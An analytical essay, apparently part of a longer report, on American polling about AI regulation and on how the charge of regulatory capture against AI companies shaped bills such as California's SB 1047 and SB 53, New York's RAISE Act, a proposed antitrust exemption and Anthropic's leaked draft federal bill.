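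In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 adults in June and July, 68 per cent said the government had done too little to regulate AI and 8 per cent said it had done too much. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) covers a larger but less carefully drawn sample of 5,154 adults. The table compares the parties. The party figures for the Annenberg survey come from a second report on it, Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026).

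| Survey | View | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, September (Ortutay and Sanders) | AI is developing too fast | about 75% | about 50% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 80% | 58% |
| Politico, September (The Express Tribune) | Pause development | 58% of Harris voters | 44% of Trump voters |
| AI Policy Institute, June | Mandatory standards over no regulation | 82% | 77% |
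| AI Policy Institute, June | Standards led by government over standards led by companies | 67% | 61% |
| Verasight, June | Independent review before release | 91% | 87% |
| Rutgers University, July–August | Regulate AI strictly | 62% | 57% |

The first two views partly measure opinion of the Trump administration, which had opposed slowing down and was responsible for what the government had or hadn't done. The gap shrinks to six points or less on questions about a specific safeguard. A pollster could therefore find a partisan fight over AI safety by asking about the president's record, or agreement by asking about testing.

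Trust in the government to regulate AI differs by party. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that by February Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans that the government could regulate AI effectively. In May, most Democrats and independents doubted that the government would ensure AI is used appropriately, while Republicans were divided, according to CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately*.

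Yet Democrats, who had less confidence in the government, were also more likely to say that it had done too little about AI. This is some evidence against the view, common in arguments about the censorship charge, that people who fear how officials will use their powers will oppose giving them any. But the questions did not mention censorship, and people who want more regulation in general may be picturing a different government from the one in office.

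Neither party gains much from distrust of AI companies. In the AP-NORC poll, about four in ten adults trusted neither party on AI, and only about half of each party's supporters thought their own party was better equipped.

### Why distrust can raise the demand for rules

A person who trusts a company has little reason to want the government to watch it. Suppose a careless AI company has a 10 per cent chance of causing a serious accident in a year, a careful one has a 2 per cent chance, and a proposed rule would lower the careless company's chance to 4 per cent. A voter who thinks one company in five is careless expects the rule to cut the average risk from 3.6 to 2.4 per cent. A voter who thinks four in five are careless expects it to cut the risk from 8.4 to 3.6 per cent, a reduction four times as large.

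But the distrustful voter also has reason to ask who wrote the rule. If careless companies drafted it to cut their risk only from 10 to 9 per cent, it would remove 0.8 points of risk instead of 4.8. Distrust therefore raises the value of regulation, but lowers it when the industry writes the rules. Most of the polls fit this. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, respondents preferred required government review to voluntary review by 65 per cent to 22.

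The economists Philippe Aghion, Yann Algan, Pierre Cahuc and Andrei Shleifer found a similar pattern across countries in *Regulation and Distrust* (2010). Countries where people trust one another less have more regulation, and people there want more of it even when they know their government is corrupt. Someone who expects a factory owner to cheat may prefer a corrupt inspector to none.

Two studies have examined whether trust is related to support for AI regulation. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) used a nationally representative survey of 1,099 Americans. People who trusted AI companies more were less likely to support restrictions such as slowing development or banning some advanced systems, while people who trusted the government more were more likely to support them. People who saw greater risks also wanted more regulation. The survey dates from 2023, when far fewer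 people had used the technology and before most of the public disputes over motives. It also can't establish causation, because enthusiasm for AI may lead people both to trust the companies and to oppose restrictions.

A newer and much larger survey does not show the same link. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. Trust in technology companies was not significantly related to agreement that "AI requires regulation", and neither was trust in government or political ideology. The difference in wording may explain much of the disagreement. A person who trusts AI companies has a reason to oppose a ban, but might still agree that AI needs some regulation, as Amodei and Altman both do.

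Lundgren and Tallberg also ran a conjoint experiment, in which people chose between two imaginary regulations whose features the researchers varied at random. Each regulation put either safety or innovation first, gave authority to either the government or technology companies, and worked either nationally or internationally. Because the features varied independently, the researchers could estimate how much each one changed the chance that people would choose a regulation.

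People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a regulation if it put safety first, but only about 3 points more likely if it gave authority to the government instead of the companies. People in China, Germany, Britain and the United States preferred government regulation. Indians and South Africans had no clear preference, and Brazilians leaned slightly towards letting companies regulate themselves.

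This preference is much weaker than the one in the AI Policy Institute's survey, where American voters chose government-led over company-led standards by 62 per cent to 24. Those voters had nothing else to consider, whereas people in the conjoint experiment also had to weigh the purpose of the regulation, and most would apparently accept a regulator they liked less to get the purpose they preferred. The capture charge should therefore do more damage when people conclude from it that a rule is not really about safety than when they learn only that companies helped to write it.

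People also support AI rules for reasons that don't depend on whether they believe AI executives. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that the government should make protecting workers a priority, and about as many said the same of keeping AI under human control. In the Annenberg survey, 69 per cent expected AI to harm privacy and data security over the next ten years, 61 per cent expected harm to children's safety online and 58 per cent to jobs. Few of these people can have learned their worries from Anthropic. When Quinnipiac asked which was the greater concern, 52 per cent named people who use AI to do harm and 33 per cent named AI agents acting on their own. Someone who dismisses Amodei's warning about escaped agents as marketing may still want the same safety tests for other reasons.

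The distrust is growing. Gallup (2026) found that 27 per cent of Americans trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly, down from 31 per cent in 2025. Among adults under 30, the figure fell from 30 per cent to 20 per cent.

### What experiments on lobbying have found

Polls can show that distrust and support coexist, but finding out how suspicion affects that support requires an experiment. Political scientists have run several experiments on how people react when they learn who influenced a policy.

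Anne Rasmussen and Stefanie Reher (2023) described policy decisions to people in Britain, the United States and Germany, with different interest groups taking part in each. People saw a decision as less legitimate when officials had consulted some interests much more than others. Agreeing with the decision generally did not make up for this. A voter who wants AI companies to test their models could therefore get that law and still think less of it after learning that officials had met mostly with the companies.

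Andreas Dür's experiments, published in 2019, seem to point the other way. He tested how an interest group's arguments for or against a policy affect people's opinions, with 6,826 participants in the first experiment. The arguments changed opinions more than the group's identity did. Similarly, in the experiment with an invented news outlet, the outlet's reputation had no detectable effect on how persuasive its article about working hours was.

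The two sets of results are compatible because they concern different judgments. Dür measured whether people favoured a policy, and Rasmussen and Reher measured whether people thought the authorities had made a decision properly. Someone can be convinced by a company's argument for safety testing and still object to the company's influence over the bill. The kind of influence also differs, because outsiders can examine the arguments a company makes in public but not what it said privately to the officials who wrote a threshold.

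If both findings hold for AI, a poll on support for a rule would miss much of the damage to the rule's legitimacy. The damage would appear later, for example when few people defend the law against a legislature that wants to repeal it, or when the public sympathises with a company that claims its competitors wrote the rules. That is a guess, since neither study followed people's behaviour over time.

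Suspicion more clearly reduces support for policies that give companies something. In *Selfish Corporations*, the economists Emanuele Colonnelli, Niels Gormsen and Tim McQuade asked Americans about bailing out large companies during the pandemic. They varied the order of the questions at random, and people supported bailouts less if they first had to think about how responsibly companies behave. Videos that praised companies' social responsibility could also reduce support, apparently because they reminded viewers of something they already thought companies did badly. Describing the economic trade-offs of a bailout raised support.

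The result about the videos is awkward for an AI company that answers the capture charge by insisting on its good intentions. It seems to conflict with Barcellos and Emett's finding that people became less cynical about a company that described commitments beyond profit. But they asked what people thought of a company, whereas Colonnelli and his colleagues asked whether to give companies public money. A firm might improve its image by stating its values and still lose the policy argument.

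A bailout obviously benefits the company that receives it. A safety rule looks like a burden, which helps explain why people who distrust AI companies want more such rules. The capture charge is that this apparent burden really benefits the companies. If people believe that, their distrust should begin to reduce their support for the rule, as it does for bailouts.

Studies of AI have come closer to this question but have not tested it directly. In *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024), people who read about deceptive uses of AI in elections were more likely to support a complete stop to AI development and to put safety before innovation. So reading about one kind of misconduct can increase support for regulation that reaches well beyond it. Fear for jobs seems to have less effect. *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence* tested news about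 how technology affects different kinds of work and found only modest changes in support for regulating the technology.

Verasight's June survey also included a small experiment on whether a measure's sponsor affects support for it. Everyone read about a bill that would make AI companies transfer half of their stock to a publicly owned fund, but only a randomly chosen half were told that the idea came from Senator Bernie Sanders. Support was 69 per cent without his name and 64 per cent with it. Among Republicans it fell from 59 to 48 per cent. With roughly 845 people in each half, a five-point difference is close to what chance alone could produce, and the Republican groups were smaller still. The experiment suggests that a disliked sponsor can somewhat reduce support for an AI measure. It doesn't isolate the effect of suspicion, because Republicans may treat a socialist senator's name as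 a clue to what the bill would do without suspecting him of hiding his reasons.

### Taxes that people take for money-raisers

Environmental taxes are a closer parallel to the pretext charge. A government that taxes fuel says it wants to reduce pollution, but voters can see that the tax also raises money. By Kelley's discounting principle, this second possible motive should make the stated one less believable.

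In *When Will People Pay to Pollute?* (2019), Malcolm Fairbrother used survey experiments in Britain and connected the unpopularity of pollution taxes with distrust of politicians. That year, he and two colleagues also studied the problem using data from 23 European countries. Large majorities believed that the climate was changing, but far fewer people wanted higher taxes on fossil fuels. Belief in the danger was much more strongly linked to support for the taxes among people who trusted their political institutions.

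Better evidence may convince people that AI is dangerous but do little to win their support for AI rules if they think the people proposing those rules have another motive.

After the yellow vest protests, which began in 2018 over fuel taxes, Thomas Douenne and Adrien Fabre surveyed about 3,000 people in France on a carbon tax that would return all its revenue in equal payments to every adult. They estimated that most households would gain money. Seventy per cent of respondents rejected the plan and 10 per cent accepted it. Most expected to lose money, and opponents tended to disregard information that they would gain. Douenne and Fabre thought this could reflect distrust, uncertainty or motivated reasoning, so not all of the 70 per cent can be attributed to suspicion.

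Earmarking gives a rough way to estimate how much suspicion reduces support for a tax. In a Norwegian study by Håkon Sælen and Steffen Kallbekken, people accepted higher fuel taxes more readily if the government promised to spend the revenue on environmental measures. A fuel tax discourages driving by the same amount wherever the money goes, so someone who cared only about that effect, and believed that the government did too, would not need the promise. If 40 per cent supported an ordinary fuel tax and 60 per cent supported an earmarked one, suspicion could have reduced support by as much as 20 points. The true figure would be lower, because some people would prefer the earmarked tax for its extra environmental spending.

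Suspicion probably reduces public support less for AI safety rules than for fuel taxes. A fuel tax costs drivers money every week, which gives them their own reason to doubt the official explanation. The expense of testing an AI model falls first on a company that most people already distrust. An AI rule that directly affected ordinary people might lose more support, as Britain's proposed social media ban did when pollsters mentioned identity checks for everyone.

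### The experiment nobody seems to have run

No published study appears to have randomly assigned some people to see the charge of regulatory capture before asking them about an AI safety rule. The polls measure suspicion that people already have, and the experiments on lobbying and bailouts concern other policies. So the size and even the direction of the charge's effect on public support are unknown.

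The experiment would not be hard to run. Everyone would read a short, accurate description of a bill, such as one requiring outside testing of the most capable models before release. A control group would read nothing else. A second group would also read that critics say the largest AI companies support the bill because it would shut out smaller competitors. A third would instead read a different criticism of the same length, perhaps that testing would delay useful products. Any criticism is likely to reduce support, so the third group is needed to test whether an accusation about motive reduces it more than an ordinary objection does.

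A fourth group would read the capture charge followed by a reply, such as that the bill exempts companies with revenue below $500 million. In real politics people usually hear both, so an effect that disappears once people hear the reply would matter much less than one that persists. The researchers could also vary whether the description named an AI company or a group of university scientists among the bill's supporters. They would need a bill that both actually supported, so that neither version would be false.

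Besides support for the bill, researchers would need to ask how likely people think a disaster is, whether they believe the bill's supporters are sincere, whether they would accept the law as legitimate if it passed, and whether they would support a similar law that officials had written without the companies. Suppose the capture charge reduced support for the original bill by 10 points and raised support for the officials' version by 6. Suspicion would then have moved most of the lost support to a different rule. If support for both fell, suspicion would have turned people against regulating AI at all. And if people became less worried about a disaster, they would be wrongly treating a speaker's interest as evidence of safety.

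The study would need almost 1,400 people in each of its four groups, or about 5,500 in total, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 70 to 65 per cent. Finding out whether the charge does five points more damage to a bill backed by a company than to one backed by scientists would take about four times as many people as comparing two groups. This is a reason to distrust any quick poll that claims to have found such a difference. Asking the same people again a month later would show whether the effect lasts, since people can remember a claim after they have forgotten who made it.

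Many Americans have already heard the charge, so the control group would not be free of it. Someone who has believed for a year that Anthropic wants a cartel will not change much on reading the charge again, so the experiment would understate its effect. Researchers could reduce this problem by asking participants about motives a few weeks beforehand and looking separately at those with no opinion. Many people have no opinion on related questions. One third of the public told Verasight that they could not judge the companies' proposals, and 56 per cent did not know enough about the dispute between Anthropic and the government to say which they trusted more to judge whether a model was safe.

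## What the capture charge has done to AI legislation

Legislators and governors have heard the capture charge far more often than most poll respondents have, so it could change AI laws even if it never moved public opinion.

### How an accusation can change a law

The charge gives a legislator a public-spirited reason to oppose a safety bill. Stopping a cartel sounds like a more responsible reason to vote no than pleasing a donor. The best evidence that the charge changed a vote would be a legislator who was undecided before hearing it and then opposed the bill. Another test is whether legislators drop the objection when the sponsor exempts small companies. Those who were worried about small companies should drop it, and those who quickly find a new objection were probably against the bill anyway.

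The charge can also divide people who want regulation, because some of them will reject a bill that an AI company asked for. If they support a different bill that is at least as strict, they were objecting to the company's involvement and not to regulation.

A sponsor may answer the capture charge by redesigning the bill. Exemptions for universities or companies with little revenue answer it directly because they protect newcomers. Amendments that remove audits or reduce liability also save large companies money, so they are better evidence of ordinary lobbying. Sometimes the dispute shifts to enforcement, and both sides may accept similar duties but disagree about whether to trust a state, a federal agency, a court or an auditor paid by the company to enforce them.

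Ordinary lobbying is mostly about a bill's effects, while the capture charge is about its intent. Opponents often move from "this bill would hurt start-ups", which can be true whoever wrote the bill, to "this bill is meant to hurt start-ups", so it is hard to separate the influence of the two arguments. A bill can also fail for other reasons while capture is being widely discussed. On 16 September 2026, four days after Amodei called for slower development, the Republican senator Rand Paul blocked a bill for an AI "kill switch" by his fellow Republican John Kennedy (Touchberry, 2026, *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*). Paul has opposed federal regulation throughout his career, which was reason enough to oppose this bill whatever he thought of Anthropic's motives.

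### Altman's licence

When Sam Altman proposed a licensing agency to the Senate in May 2023, he said it should cover only the most capable models and leave smaller companies and open-source developers alone. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI companies, also wanted a new agency, but he raised the capture charge at the same hearing, warning that a badly designed scheme might do little except keep out small competitors.

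Despite the warning, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the Democrat and the Republican who led the hearing, published an outline that September for a law under which an independent body would license the most advanced models. Congress did not pass such a law. Altman then abandoned the idea, telling another Senate committee in May 2025 that it would be "disastrous" to require government approval before a company could release a model.

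OpenAI had other reasons to change its position. The new administration disliked regulation, and OpenAI itself would have had to wait for approvals. If Altman had wanted licensing mainly to keep out competitors, he would have had more reason to want it in 2025, when OpenAI had much more business to protect. The capture charge may still have had a slower effect, since none of the main state bills that followed required a licence. But those bills' sponsors had plenty of other reasons not to require one, including the expense of setting up a licensing agency.

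### California's vetoed bill

The first major test came in California, where Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. In its final form the bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass deaths or $500 million in damage, to be able to shut the models down, and to hire outside auditors.

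The bill's supporters included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk, the Hollywood actors' union and more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, as did several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. The opposition of three of the largest incumbents counts against the claim that the bill was a plot by incumbents. Anthropic asked for changes in July and, after getting many of them, wrote in August that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

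The debate over small developers was mostly about open-weight models. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued that companies would stop releasing such models if they could be held liable for what strangers did with altered copies. This would hurt universities and start-ups that build on those models, even though the bill did not cover them. Li co-founded an AI company in which Andreessen Horowitz had invested, but her argument about the bill's effects did not depend on anyone's motives.

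Wiener amended the bill to answer such complaints. He lifted the shutdown duty for copies outside the developer's control and exempted anyone who spent less than $10 million adapting a model. Most opponents stayed opposed. Some would probably have fought any version, but those worried about open models still had a consistent objection, because the original developer remained responsible for these cheaper adaptations.

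Other amendments made the bill easier on every company it covered, not just small ones. In August legislators dropped a proposed new regulator and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Both changes weakened the bill, and Anthropic had asked for them in what was ordinary lobbying by a leading developer.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that the bill ignored whether a company used its model in a risky setting. He also said that covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous. Wiener had defended the size threshold as protection for small developers, but it became one of the governor's reasons for rejecting the bill. Newsom's message did not mention capture or incumbents.

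The capture charge therefore accompanied the bill's defeat more than it caused it. Concern for small developers changed the bill's text, but Newsom's stated reason for the veto would have justified regulating more of them. Some people instead accused him of helping an incumbent, and Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation* describes the veto as "widely seen as a way to protect OpenAI". That perception doesn't prove his motive, just as the companies' gains don't prove theirs.

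### The narrower laws that followed

Newsom asked a group of experts, including Li, to recommend an alternative, and their June 2025 report emphasised disclosure. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, consists mostly of disclosure rules for frontier developers and also protects whistleblowing employees. It has no duty of care and no shutdown requirement. An earlier version would have required outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote.

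Shortly before the bill passed, lawmakers also added the $500 million revenue threshold above which the heaviest duties apply. Under the law, the state will plan a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups, an idea carried over from SB 1047. Anthropic endorsed the bill, while OpenAI and Meta did not. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

New York's RAISE Act followed a similar course. The legislature passed the bill in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The table compares the bills.

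| Bill | Developers with the main duties | Main duties | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed | Those training a model with over 10^26 operations and $100 million | Reasonable care, shutdown ability, outside audits | A share of the model's training cost |
| SB 53 | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | Published safety plans, incident reports | $1 million |
| RAISE Act, as passed | Those that had spent over $100 million on training frontier models | Safety plans, incident reports, no release of unreasonably dangerous models | $30 million |
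| RAISE Act, as amended | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | Published safety plans, incident reports | $3 million |

The revenue threshold is probably the clearest effect of the capture charge on American law, and it is the kind of change one would expect the charge to produce. But complaints about the effect on start-ups would have been enough to produce it without any claim about motive. The charge cannot explain the smaller fines or the missing audits, which helped the largest companies most. California's maximum fine equals about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its August 2026 rate.

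The threshold did not end the criticism either. Collin McCune, who handles government affairs for Andreessen Horowitz, gave SB 53 credit for considering start-ups but said it still risked entrenching the biggest companies. He objected to any state regulation of how companies develop models, so no exemption could have satisfied him on that point.

During the same months, OpenAI made a related accusation against some of the bill's supporters, that a competitor was acting through a charity instead of through a regulator. In a lawsuit brought by Musk, it subpoenaed Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, a small group that had campaigned for SB 53, and demanded his messages about the bill, among other things. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was funding its critics, which Encode denied.

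### Sacks, Clark and the fight over state laws

Two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay about his fear of the systems his company was building. He compared people to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom, turns on the light and finds that they are creatures. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, replied on 14 October 2025 that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

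Clark called the attack perplexing. A week later Amodei published a longer answer, arguing that harming start-ups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers, and that SB 53 spared the small ones. He said he would prefer a single national standard but did not want to wait for one.

Sacks was partly right about Anthropic's influence. In an October 2026 reply, Amodei wrote that the company had "played a key role in SB53" and had argued for a stronger version (reproduced in Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). But state legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025, many on subjects such as faked images and chatbots for children. One company can't have been principally responsible for all of them, and in 2024 Anthropic had asked Wiener to weaken the best-known bill of the kind Sacks disliked.

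The accusation was useful to supporters of preemption, who wanted Congress to override state AI laws. They could argue that those laws were one company's scheme against its competitors, and that overriding them would protect start-ups. Without that argument, preemption looked more like a favour to the industry.

Congress had already refused once to block state AI laws. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, had proposed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which legislators later tied to federal broadband money. PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* reports that the Senate removed the ban in July 2025 by 99 votes to 1, after weeks of criticism from governors of both parties. J. B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen accused "those same Big Tech companies" that had blocked social media rules of wanting "a stealth measure" against state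 AI laws (Public Citizen's *Bipartisan Opposition to Cruz’s AI Moratorium Gains Momentum*). So opponents of preemption also suspected a hidden aim, but they suspected companies of trying to escape regulation, not of trying to burden competitors with it.

Sacks led a second attempt late that year, to add preemption to the annual defence bill. He had just accused a company of capture, yet his own allies included Meta, OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz. All four had argued for a federal standard that would override the states, according to Insurance Journal (2025), which reported the plan's failure in early December. Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee that handles the defence bill, called the language a giveaway to Big Tech. Mike Rogers, the Republican who chaired the House committee, made a more procedural objection, that the committees involved did not agree on it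 (Washington Examiner's *AI regulation ban eludes White House despite defense bill push*).

Sacks's charge therefore failed to win the vote where it was most useful. Those who called the measure a giveaway were on the winning side both times, but their accusation probably wasn't decisive either. Governors were defending their own powers, and Rogers could have made the same procedural complaint about a bill on any subject. After the second defeat, President Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, which did not require persuading Congress.

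In June 2026 two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed a compromise draft called the Great American AI Act. It included national rules on catastrophic risk and would have overridden state laws for three years. A safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). Industry and labour groups also opposed it (Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026)). In July the two sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, which was based on the draft.

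### Permission to slow down together

Amodei's September 2026 plan needed competitors to agree on how fast to develop AI. Antitrust law exists largely to stop competitors from making such agreements, and safety arguments have come up in antitrust cases before. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of using an agreement to share pollution-control technology as a way to delay installing it. The carmakers settled without admitting this. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers whose members had agreed not to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering could be dangerous. The Court said that anyone who thought an industry needed less competition should ask Congress for an exemption.

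Senators Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, had proposed one for AI before Amodei published his plan. AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026) says the bill reached the Senate on 23 July and lists no action since. A summary from Schiff's office, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), presents it mainly as a defence against Chinese companies that copy American models by questioning them millions of times. The bill would let developers warn one another about such attacks without fear of a lawsuit. Google and Encode supported it.

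The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) goes beyond warnings and also lets companies agree to delay or limit the training, testing or release of AI, provided that their "exclusive purpose" is to reduce certain serious risks. Those risks include help with biological weapons, loss of human control, and AI that improves itself dangerously. Before acting, the companies must tell the Justice Department which risk they are addressing and what they will restrict. If sued, they must prove their good faith and their purpose.

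These are real safeguards, but critics who feared a cartel could find support in the details. Schiff's summary says that price-fixing, market allocation and boycotts would stay illegal, but the bill's clause on this mentions only the sharing of information and assistance, not agreements to delay. This may be less alarming than it looks, since an agreement on prices isn't an agreement to delay AI and would get no protection anyway. The sponsors may also have had little choice, because jointly withholding a product is already close to what the clause forbids. However, the companies would not need the department's approval, and their agreement could last indefinitely. The bill would also keep their notice secret, so the public couldn't see what they had agreed to or why.

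The test of purpose would be the hardest part of the bill to apply. Suppose three companies postpone their next models for six months. Each sells its current model for $10 per unit of work, and the new models would have lowered the price to $6. If customers buy 100 million units a month, the delay costs them $2.4 billion, which the companies keep whether they acted for safety or for profit. A judge would have to decide which purpose they had, and the bill would allow no more than an "insubstantial part" of the action to have a purpose other than safety. Most large companies would find that hard to prove about any decision they make.

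Critics attacked the proposed antitrust exemption almost as soon as Amodei's plan appeared. On 14 September the conservative site Townhall published *Congress Wants to Hand Big AI a Government-Protected Monopoly* (Bolt, 2026). The next day Cruz and Hawley rejected the exemption at a Senate hearing. Cruz said that AI executives wanted to "lock in our monopoly status", according to a Politico account reposted in *Smackdown for AI companies seeking ‘antitrust exemption’* (Mark, 2026). Hawley asked whether three or four of the most powerful companies in history should get an exemption "so that they can, what, collude together?"

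The charge probably mattered less to Cruz's position than to Hawley's. Cruz had sought a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, so the charge gave him a new reason to resist something he was unlikely to favour. Hawley had opposed that ban and wanted AI companies to face more legal constraints. On the day he rejected the exemption, the part of the safety agenda that would have eased legal constraints on those companies, he and Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

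The same division appeared on the left. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for an exemption a ruse but also proposed a structure for safety talks. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for more safety regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The two requests are less contradictory than he implied, because a company afraid to slow down alone might reasonably ask for both. The administration called the exemption "moat-digging", meaning building a barrier against competitors (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

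The antitrust exemption is the best candidate for a case in which the capture charge changed an outcome. The critics gave the charge as their reason, several of them had power over the result, and Hawley at least was not looking for an excuse to avoid regulation. The idea had some chance at first, since senators at one point in 2026 got a narrow exemption into the defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). It became much harder to pass once people associated it with a slowdown that the leading companies wanted. But an antitrust exemption would have attracted talk of cartels whoever proposed it, because it allows competitors to cooperate.

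Companies may not need an antitrust exemption for everything they want to do. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether existing law could distinguish genuine safety cooperation from collusion, or whether the agencies should give clearer guidance. The Justice Department can already tell companies in advance whether it intends to challenge a plan. This process would suit a joint testing standard better than an agreement to postpone products, and it wouldn't prevent a customer from suing.

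### Anthropic's leaked draft

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. The most damaging criticism came from people who want stricter AI laws. In *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, Gold (2026) described a company long seen as safety-minded that suddenly had to defend itself.

Under the draft, outside evaluators would examine frontier developers and their models. The evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent danger would have 72 hours to report it. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only over a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of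 death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control.

To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluator and would have to consider the harm that blocking it would do to the developer, its users and the public. Calvin, the lawyer OpenAI had subpoenaed, objected that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*). Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits, because the draft set no standards for them.

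The draft would also have overridden SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar law in Illinois, although it left child-safety laws alone. The FRONTIER Act would override those laws too, and Anthropic's version added language barring state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. Calvin thought this would probably make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is under existing law. Hashim found some improvements on the FRONTIER Act, including stronger provisions on company security and on AI that automates AI research.

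Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered for the company in a statement that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino explained that congressional offices had wanted to see how Anthropic's published proposals might look as a bill, and that the draft did not contain everything the company hoped for. The thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion came from California law. The power to halt a model was substantial, he wrote, and "should be guarded against abuse", but the standard of proof should not be so high that the government could never use it.

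Cimino conceded more on preemption. Anthropic had said since 2024 that Congress should override state safety laws only in return for a very strong national standard. He promised to revise the draft so that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down its models. The announcement came within four days of the leak (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). In his own reply to Calvin, Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the draft better and listed commercially costly things it had done for safety.

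The usual capture charge doesn't fit the draft well. A company that wanted to keep out competitors would hardly make it difficult for the government to block competitors' models, or let competitors choose and pay their own evaluators. Hashim and Mowshowitz both suggest a more likely motive, fear of the government. The Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June, and requiring the government to convince a court first would have given the company some protection. That fear may be justified, but it led Anthropic to seek a rule that would protect every frontier developer, including any whose model deserved to be blocked. The draft is closer to the weak regulation that most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed had feared.

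Suspicion of Anthropic's motives made the reaction angrier, but the critics mainly objected to particular clauses, which would have been just as bad in a bill by university scientists. Encode's behaviour supports this reading. It attacked Anthropic's draft but had supported the Schiff and Banks exemption, so it was not simply rejecting whatever AI companies wanted. The backlash made Anthropic promise a different text, but it was mostly criticism of a bad rule rather than an accusation of capture.

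### The November elections

The elections of 3 November 2026 gave the industry's opponents of regulation a chance to show that voters agreed with them. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026), the news site Transformer judged that the industry's campaign groups had done poorly and pro-safety groups had done well. One pro-safety group, Public First Action, was an easy target for a campaign against capture because Anthropic had given it $20 million. If the capture charge had turned many voters against AI rules, candidates backed by the pro-safety groups should have done worse.

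This is only weak evidence against the charge's influence, because AI seems to have decided few votes, though Transformer found exceptions in some local races and ballot measures. Candidates of both parties talked about jobs, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills that people blamed on data centres. These issues have little to do with whether Anthropic wants a cartel.

A large swing toward one party can also make a campaign group look more persuasive than it was. Suppose Democrats won 70 per cent of the close races. A group that had backed 15 Democrats and 5 Republicans in those races would expect 12 winners, and one that had backed 5 Democrats and 15 Republicans would expect 8, even if no voter had thought about AI. To measure the groups' influence, someone would have to compare their candidates with similar candidates of the same party who got no help.

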